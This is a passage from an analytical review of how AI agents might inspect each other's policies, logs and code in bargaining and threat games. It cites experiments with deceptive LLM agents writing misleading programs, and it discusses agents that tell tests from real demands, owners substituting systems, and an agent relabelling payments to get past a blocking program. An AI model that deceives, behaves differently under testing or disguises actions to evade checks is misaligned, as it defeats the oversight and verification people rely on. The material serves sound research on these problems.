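Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check. These are some of the results:

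| Model | Correct with the original code | Correct with all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names removes hints such as a function called "tit for tat". Accuracy fell only a little, which suggests that the better models followed the program's logic. They made more mistakes with programs that choose at random.

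Even 85% accuracy might not be enough to protect a target that refuses every demand. Suppose a share $p$ of targets always refuse, the rest always concede, and a challenger reads either kind of code correctly with probability $a$. When its reading is that the target will refuse, it stays away only if that reading is more likely right than wrong:

$$pa > (1-p)(1-a), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad a > 1-p.$$

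If 10% of targets always refuse, the challenger must read programs with more than 90% accuracy before it should hold back its demand from a target that appears to refuse. At 85% accuracy, such a target has only a 39% chance of really refusing, so the challenger still makes its demand. A log of past refusals could provide the additional evidence needed. Newer models probably read short programs more accurately than the ones in this test, which would reduce the need for a log.

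### Rewriting after every match

In the main experiment, two agents built on the same model, Kimi K2, played ten consecutive matches of ten rounds each, writing new programs before each match. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2 points.

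Before each match, the model described its strategy in words, which its opponent never saw, and then turned the description into code. The model and its program had access to different information:

| | Opponent's current code | Opponent's code from the last match | Past play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, while writing | No | Yes | All earlier matches |
| Program, while playing | Yes | Only what the model built in | Moves in the current match |

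Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions. The first was to maximise their score. The second was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, while defending themselves against exploitation. In the third, the researchers invited the agents to mislead the opponent where this would help, and reminded them that the opponent would later see their code.

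Cooperative, self-interested and deceptive agents all generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. The self-interested and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent, but the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the purpose of each program. It found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while only deceptive agents regularly wrote programs designed to mislead. GPT-4o could also read the agents' private strategy descriptions, so it could spot deception more easily than an opponent could.

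For these pairings, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average scores but not cooperation rates. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would have defected against any program whose text differed from its own. But the instructions also suggested falling back on tit for tat if the code was hard to interpret, so some of the cooperation may have come from responding to the opponent's last move rather than from reading its code.

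Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen in a large population if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. If $x_i$ is the share of agents with instruction $i$, $f_i$ their average score and $\bar f$ the average score of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents take over from any mixed starting population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents is stable, but so is a population of only deceptive agents. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, much as the theory of program equilibrium would predict. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a study by Hutter in which agents that learned by trial and error could see each other's policies and still didn't settle on cooperation.

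### A good reading and a faulty program

Before its ninth match of the Coin Game, one deceptive agent analysed its opponent's previous program. It concluded that the opponent walked towards a coin by a fixed rule, never chose at random, and ignored both past moves and the other player's code. The agent planned to copy this rule into its own program, use it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, and pick the move that gave it the biggest advantage. This was a good plan if the opponent kept the same rule.

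The program the model then wrote carries out the plan badly. It appears to mix up the two players' coins when predicting which one the opponent will chase, so it usually expects the opponent to go for the agent's coin. But the model's analysis implied that the opponent would normally go for its own. The program also receives the opponent's current code but never uses it, so if the opponent had changed its rule since the last match, the predictions would still be based on the old rule.

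Most of the planned deception never reached the code either. The finished program contains neither the decoy function nor the misleading comments that the model had planned. Anyone reading it could see that it tries out the opponent's replies.

### Current code or past play?

Programs used the opponent's current code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. These changes might mean that past play had replaced code reading, or that the model was reading the opponent's old code and building its conclusions into the new program, as it did in the Coin Game example. GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of programs written after the first match as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

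The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every model received its opponent's previous code along with the results of earlier matches, and every program received the current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner would have needed one condition that hid the code but kept the history, and another that hid the history but kept the code. To separate the effects of old and current code, they would have needed to hide each one in turn. Comparing the first match with later ones can't isolate these effects either, because the models had also had more practice by the later matches.

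The history was also private to each pair. If an agent exploited one opponent, the next opponent couldn't see that, so the experiment doesn't test a shared log.

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) ran part of the missing comparison in *RevengeBench*. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four competitive games. They had five rounds to improve their programs and saw the results after each. Some received none of the opponent's code, some received a reconstruction of it based on the opponent's behaviour, and some received the real source code.

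Every model won more often with the reconstruction than with no code, and most often with the real code. For the strongest models, the real code's advantage shrank over the five rounds because they learned to win from the results alone. Weaker models kept more of that advantage. Experience therefore made inspection less important for capable readers, although the opposite could be true in other settings. Rahmani and colleagues couldn't test whether code makes experience less important, because they had no condition with code but without results.

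Attempts to reconstruct hidden programs suggest how much a language model can learn about a policy from a detailed log. Twelve models watched hidden programs play against a range of opponents and tried to write programs that would act the same way. The best model closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program's actions and the hidden program's, while the weakest closed 34%. Letting the models design opponents to test the hidden program helped mainly the stronger ones. When the researchers replaced the detailed record with a written summary, GPT-5's average error barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.17, but GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

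A challenger could use a detailed log in the same way to estimate how large a demand has to be before a target refuses it. This would be harder than in these games, because the hidden programs never changed or reacted to being tested, whereas a target might refuse small demands to mislead anyone reading its log. Rahmani and colleagues also ran their contests only against the opponents they had reconstructed best, so a typical reconstruction may give a smaller advantage.

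### Policies in ordinary language

An agent's policy could also be a written instruction rather than code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical version of program equilibrium in which language models act as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. Glass tested policies written entirely in ordinary language.

In Glass's game, one player either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps it all, and the other has no say. Each player has a short document that describes how it decides. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and applies the first player's policy. Nine policies met each other and themselves in both roles, and the first player shared in 55 of 81 cases. The total scores for four of them were:

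| Policy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share back | 59.1 |
| Share only with cooperative policies that don't reward exploiters | 59.0 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. The results are encouraging for readable policies because conditional sharers did well without any history. But the language model carried out the documents faithfully, and no player could publish one policy and follow another.

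The result also depended on how the model resolved circular rules. If two players each share only with those who would share back, their rules are consistent with both sharing or both taking. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, and Glass acknowledges that this choice came from the model rather than either policy.

The same ambiguity could determine the outcome of a confrontation. Suppose the target's policy is to concede only if the challenger will make its demand, and the challenger's policy is to make its demand only if the target will concede. Both policies are consistent with the challenger demanding and the target conceding, in which case the target loses 4 in the running example, and with the challenger staying away, in which case the target loses nothing. Agents that resolved this circularity differently could end up in conflict even though each had read the other's policy.

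Policies that are easy to read can also conflict. The second policy in the table takes everything from players that always share, because their generosity rewards exploiters. Another of Glass's policies protects such players by taking from any player that would take from them. Both policies punish players that always take, but they also take from each other. Being easy to read still helps, because with Glass's payoffs a player gives up only about a fifth as much by sharing once as it loses when another player refuses to share with it.

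### An experiment with threats

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to give agents built on language models a surrogate goal, the decoy for threats that Clifton's agenda suggested. It studies how the agents behave, but leaves open whether a log or an inspection would convince a challenger that threatening the decoy works as well as threatening an agent's real interests.

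A more direct test would have language models write policies for targets that each face 20 challengers in turn. Researchers could vary whether challengers can read a shared log and whether they can read the target's current policy, which gives four versions of the experiment. If a shared log makes conceding worse for targets, they should refuse more often when challengers can read it. If inspection makes reputation less important, the log should have a smaller effect when challengers can also read the policy.

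The researchers would have to keep each target's policy unchanged from the first demand onward in some runs and let the model rewrite it between demands in others. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether challengers were learning from the log about the current policy or about the model that would write the next one.

### The model behind the program

The Coin Game program is about 60 lines long, and a careful reader can work out what it does. The model that wrote it is a large neural network, which is much harder to inspect. The model's private instructions, which its opponents never saw, also influenced its programs.

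During a match, a program can only do what its code specifies, so an opponent that can read the code has little need to know about the model that wrote it. But the model writes a new program before the next match, and the opponent can't inspect how the model will decide what to write. The old programs and their results are then the best evidence available about the model and its instructions.

If an agent published a short program for answering threats, challengers could predict its answer to a demand made now. They would still need an interaction log to judge whether the model or its owner would replace the program once a serious threat arrived.

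## Partial inspection of a deployed agent's policy

A challenger can rarely read everything that determines how a deployed agent answers a demand. The challenger may know which company trained the underlying model, or have watched a copy of the agent respond to a few test demands. Duclaux and colleagues, who settled the open question about FairBot, also extended the theory of program games to this kind of partial knowledge.

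### Beliefs instead of source code

In their model, each player still submits a program, but that program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be using, with a probability for each. It depends on the program the opponent submitted, but several programs can produce the same belief. If the belief always identifies the right program with certainty, the model becomes an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, each player is effectively choosing an action in the original game.

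A program then needs a rule for acting on uncertain evidence. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a *caution level*, and the program cooperates if it thinks the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with is at least that high. The challenger in the running example similarly makes its demand when it thinks a concession is more than 50% likely.

FairBot loses its protection against exploitation when it has only partial knowledge of its opponent. It may cooperate because most of the programs on its list of possible opponents would cooperate, even though its actual opponent defects.

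### Changes that the other side cannot see

An owner makes what Duclaux and colleagues call an *undetectable deviation* by replacing a policy with another that looks the same from outside but gives a different answer. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it has submitted, any belief that program receives and any action the player wants, the opponent can't distinguish the submitted program from some other program that would take that action given the same belief.

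If both players have undetectable deviations, inspection provably doesn't change the outcomes of pure equilibria, where neither player picks its program at random. These outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the game without inspection.

If two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but defects. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. The player who switched does better, so cooperation can't be an equilibrium.

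Inspection has to be fairly coarse for this to happen, because every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each possible action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four such groups. If inspection sorts the programs into five or more groups, at least one group contains a single program, and a player who submits that program can't switch to the other action without being noticed.

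In the running example, both equilibria still exist when changes are undetectable. Either the target concedes to a demand, or the challenger stays away because it expects a refusal. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the target must concede, but the target can't use inspection to move from the first equilibrium to the second. If it installs a policy of refusing every demand, challengers can't detect the change and keep making demands, which now end in conflict.

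### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with eight small programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator lost 1.

Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that inspection removes, from 0 to 1. At a transparency of 0.48, for example, a program is on average about as uncertain as if it had narrowed eight possible opponents down to three equally likely ones. The programs' identities are blurred in one of two ways, making it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code.

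| Caution level | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. Programs that cooperate only when certain need complete transparency, while those that cooperate at even odds need very little.

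Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

The sharp threshold in the main results depends partly on the assumption that the programs can't find certain proofs within their limits. How long those proofs have to be is an unsolved question, and the outcomes of some matchups depend on it. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but the more cautious programs can also sustain it in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

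The experiments contain no threats, and the researchers decided how much each program revealed. In a real deployment, owners would decide that, and challengers would have to spend resources to learn about a program.

### Paying to inspect

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In its example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, she and the company split a $50,000 profit; otherwise, the AI system takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the system in isolation and see what it would do.

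Without this option, Alice keeps her money in the bank. With it, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without testing it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

A cheaper test wouldn't make Alice test more often. If it cost $1,000, she would still use it five times out of six, because at that rate cheating is no better for the company than honesty. The company would cheat only 1% of the time. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects to be cheated and walks away without testing, would also remain.

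The same problem is worse for a target that wants to deter demands. If challengers expect every target to concede, none of them will pay to inspect one. A target that installs a refusing policy then gets no credit for it and loses 7 instead of 4. This remains an equilibrium at any inspection cost above zero. Kovařík and colleagues find that paying the other side to inspect removes this equilibrium in threat games, provided the inspector responds sensibly to what it learns. So a target that really refuses has a reason to cover its challengers' inspection costs, and perhaps a little more.

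However, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that someone who receives a subsidy to inspect may do a careless job and keep part of the money.

Their paper lets the inspector learn only how likely each action is, instead of assuming that inspection reveals the exact action. This is more realistic for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. In their version of the investment story, Alice can lend $100,000 and share a profit of $40,000. The borrower can make the robot honest just over 83% of the time, which leaves lending barely worthwhile. Alice then earns too little to cover the cost of inspecting, so she stops inspecting, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend. Inspection becomes useful again if she can also lend on safer, less profitable terms. The borrower then has to keep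 the robot honest about 88% of the time to get her full trust, and both sides profit if inspection is cheap enough.

A target could also benefit from randomizing its answers. It only has to refuse slightly more than half of all demands to make a demand unprofitable for a challenger that inspects its policy. With a refusal rate of 51%, the target would lose about 5.5 on average to a challenger that never inspected the policy, compared with 7 if it always refused.

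### From readable weights to a predictable answer

All these models assume that inspection gives a correct result. For an agent built on a large neural network, even complete access to the weights is far from enough to ensure this. Leskelä compares the problem to neuroscience in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still can't explain most of what those neurons do. Leskelä adds that an inspector that can interpret an agent's decisions in general may still be unable to verify what the agent will do in a particular negotiation, especially if the agent is more capable than the inspector or wants to mislead it.

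*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to close this gap by working out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues expected it to help agents reason about each other, but they counted the gap between their toy programs and large networks among the main obstacles. Even for twelve small programs, their machine-checked proofs and the logic behind them run to about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of these lines over about two months, and a few matchups remain unresolved.

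A rough prediction may be enough for a challenger, which needs to know only whether the chance of a refusal is above one half. An interpretability tool that got this right 80% of the time would be useful even if it explained little else. It would be much less useful for ruling out a rare exception, such as a policy that concedes only to demands from one particular company.

The weights are only part of an agent's policy, because an operator can change the prompt, tools and memory separately. If 30% of the firms that use a model have told it never to pay, a challenger that identifies the model but not the prompt should put the chance of a refusal at about 30%. To predict more accurately, the challenger would have to see the agent's whole configuration and know whether a person can overrule the agent.

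### Is this the system that will answer?

An owner could show one system to challengers and run another. Kovařík and colleagues mention fake source code as a limitation of their approach, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists the same obstacle, since an agent must show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. Hardware and cryptography offer two ways to show this.

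*Hardware attestation* relies on a chip that holds a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs it together with a random number from the challenger, which prevents the owner from reusing an old signature. The challenger checks whether the fingerprint matches the system it inspected. The method adds little computation to each answer, so it suits large models. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the owner, who may keep the machine in its own building, hasn't extracted the key.

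In a *cryptographic proof of inference*, the owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights and later proves that a particular answer came from those weights and a particular input. The challenger can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the method doesn't require a special chip. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and the amount grows with the size of the model.

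Owners could avoid most of that work by proving only a sample of answers. Suppose an agent's log has 10,000 entries and its owner secretly used another system for 5% of them. If challengers choose 60 entries at random and ask for proofs, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. But an owner who overrides the agent only once, when a very large demand arrives, would almost certainly escape detection. Challengers should therefore always ask for proofs of the answers to the largest demands.

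Neither method shows what the system will do next. A chip can prove that a network is running without making the network easier to understand, and a proof covers one answer at a time. The two methods also cannot detect payments the owner makes through another channel.

The owner might also change the policy after the inspection, and is most tempted to do so once a demand has arrived. Repeating the attestation just before each demand would catch earlier changes but not one made after the demand. Delaying policy changes might work better. If the hardware requires a day's notice before accepting a new policy and the challenger needs an answer within an hour, the target has to answer using the policy it displayed.

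### Tests that look like tests

The theorem about undetectable deviations also applies to a challenger that runs a copy of the agent on test demands. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an inspector sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the owner can change its behaviour on every other input without the inspector noticing. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from a real demand. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

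DiGiovanni and Clifton had to guard against the same problem in their much simpler programs, which simulate each other several levels deep. They withhold the level number from the programs, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

An agent can benefit from recognising only some of the tests. As the earlier calculation showed, an ordinary target that can't tell tests from real demands does better by refusing if more than 3/7 of the demands it sees are tests. Suppose 60% are tests, so it refuses, but it then learns to spot some of them without ever mistaking a real demand for a test. Once it spots more than half of the tests, fewer than 3/7 of the remaining demands are tests. It then does better by refusing in the tests it recognises and conceding to everything else, including every real demand.

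Owners can distort the evidence even if their agents behave the same in tests and in deployment. An agent that refuses only one demand in five will still produce about ten refusals in 50 private tests, and its owner could publish only those ten. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and choose which results to show. The sender does worse than if it could commit to showing nothing else, provided that the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments it can run and that it could gain by choosing among the results. So an honest owner also has reason to let challengers choose the tests, or to have someone else count them.

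### Why an owner might refuse inspection

An owner that doesn't intend to cheat may still have good reasons to keep its agent's policy private. For example, the policy may reveal the worst terms the agent would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which a party that learns this will offer terms the other is only just willing to accept. A target faces the same risk if its policy reveals that it concedes whenever conceding would lose it less than a conflict, and that a conflict would lose it 7. A challenger that had planned to demand something worth 4 could then demand almost 7.

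Firms also have reason to limit inspection to protect trade secrets, since an agent's weights and prompts may be the most valuable things they own. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that different agents' ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

Inspection can also expose weaknesses unrelated to the negotiation. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect their share of the money with a four-letter password. Normally the other partner wouldn't risk guessing among 456,976 possibilities. But a partner who could easily simulate the password's owner would learn the password and steal the money. The owner foresees this and turns down the business, so both miss out on the profit. A later paper by Kovařík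 and colleagues shows that in cases like this, both can be better off if inspection reveals only the probabilities of the owner's choices. The partner would then learn that the password is random, but not what it is.

Hiding a policy can look suspicious, but DiGiovanni and Clifton review exceptions, including cases where disclosure takes substantial resources or where neither side is sure whether the other can disclose anything. AI agents currently fit both exceptions fairly well. If few agents can prove anything about their policies, a target that shows nothing won't attract much suspicion. That would change if attestation became routine.

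### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries that go to war because one of them has a weakness that inspection would reveal. The first country offers to divide some territory. It doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak, and if it thinks strength is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country will reject. The strong country could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country would then attack there. Without inspections, the first country wouldn't risk guessing where to attack, so the strong country keeps the inspectors out and the two go to war.

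Conditional disclosure solves this. The second country reveals its strength only if the first has already committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players can commit and disclose in this way, they can reach any feasible outcome in which each expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it.

They also wrote a program that does this by simulation, building on Oesterheld's method of cooperating outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A player can gain a little by deviating, up to a fraction

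$$\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

of the highest payoff in the game. That is about 11% if $\varepsilon$ is 5%, and 2% if it is 1%. Reducing it makes the simulations much longer. They are sure to stop only once outright cooperation comes up at two levels in a row, which takes about 420 levels on average when $\varepsilon$ is 5% and about 10,100 when it is 1%.

An agent that shares its code may expose private information before the reader has decided whether to disclose anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure "box". The copies would read each other's full code and report only what each agent had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

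### Proving one property only

A target that wants to deter threats only has to prove that it won't concede, and can keep the rest of its policy private. Proving that it refuses every demand backed by a threat doesn't reveal how much a conflict would hurt it, what it would pay in an ordinary sale or how its model works. But if it proves that it refuses demands above 5, challengers will know to ask for 5.

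Even the simpler property is hard to prove about a large network, but the owner may not need to prove it. The owner could instead put a short program between the agent and its bank account, and publish that program. If the program blocks any payment to someone who has made a threat, challengers can ignore whatever the network might output. Leskelä similarly suggests separating a commitment from the complexities of the agent that makes it, so that outsiders can understand how the commitment works.

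The short program's weakness is that it has to recognise threats. A network could get a payment past it by describing the payment as a refund or a consulting fee. Leskelä has a related worry that agents built from separate parts might use a trustworthy-looking module in an underhand way. A rule that blocks all unusual payments for two days would be easier to verify, but it would also delay honest refunds and deter only challengers who can't wait two days.

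### Checking a policy against the log

A log can help establish whether the displayed policy is the one in use. The challenger runs the demands recorded in the log through the displayed policy and compares the answers with those in the log. The challenger doesn't need to understand the policy to do this.

Suppose the log contains 30 demands, and the displayed policy's answers match all 30 recorded ones. If the target had actually used a different policy that agrees with the displayed one 80% of the time, the chance of a perfect match would be $0.8^{30}$, or about one in 800. For agents that answer partly at random, the challenger would have to compare how often each answer occurs.

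Comparing the log with tests of a copy also helps detect agents that recognise tests, which neither source could do alone. The logged answers came from confrontations where the losses were real. If the target conceded to a demand last month and a copy of the same policy refuses it in a test today, then either the policy has changed or the copy has noticed that nothing is at stake.

But the log covers only the kinds of demand that have already occurred. If none of the 30 demands was worth more than 10, the owner could have changed how the policy treats larger ones, and the comparison would not reveal the change.

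### What a past concession means

Inspection can also show what a past concession implies about future ones. A single concession is so damaging in Kreps and Wilson's model partly because readers have only the log. A log might show that a target once gave in to a demand worth 1. The target may always choose whichever option loses less, in which case it will also concede to a demand worth 4. Or it may have a rule to settle anything worth up to 1 and refuse the rest. A challenger that can read the policy can tell which rule the target follows.

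Suppose a target's public log shows that it once conceded to a demand worth 1. If 100 later challengers conclude from the log that it will concede to demands worth 4, its total loss is 401. If they can all see from its policy that it refuses anything above 1, each can get at most 1, and its total loss is at most 101. A target that occasionally settles small disputes therefore has more reason to allow inspection when its log is public.

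Inspection is also the best way to tell whether an old concession still matters. If each log entry included the fingerprint of the configuration that produced it, readers could ignore concessions made by a policy the target no longer runs. They would still want to see how the new policy differs, because an owner could get a new fingerprint by changing one irrelevant word in the prompt.

Leskelä describes how both kinds of evidence might combine across a network of agents. Agent A can trust agent B because they share many internal parts. B can trust agent C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can't read each other and have no history together, but they may be able to verify an agreement through B.

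### When reputation decides who gets inspected

If inspection isn't free, a challenger has to decide whether to bother, and the log affects that decision. Inspection is worth most to a challenger that is unsure what the target will do. Suppose it costs 1. A challenger whose estimate of a refusal is $p$ would otherwise earn $4 - 8p$ by making its demand, or nothing by staying away. If it inspects first, it demands only from targets that will concede, and earns

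$$4(1-p) - 1.$$

Comparing these gives three ranges:

| Challenger's estimate that the target will refuse | Best response when inspection costs 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Make the demand without inspecting |
| 25% to 75% | Inspect, then decide |
| Above 75% | Stay away without inspecting |

An ordinary target whose log has raised the estimated chance of a refusal to 80% can therefore keep up its bluff, even though anyone could expose it for a price of 1. A target that really does refuse every demand but has no log may also go uninspected. If challengers put the chance of a refusal at only 10%, they will make their demands without reading its policy, and it will have to refuse a few before anyone thinks the policy worth reading.

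Such a bluff would be riskier if challengers shared the cost of inspection. A company that inspected a target once and sold the result to 20 challengers could charge each as little as 0.05. Each challenger would then do better to buy the result unless its estimate was below about 1% or above about 99%, and few logs justify an estimate that extreme.
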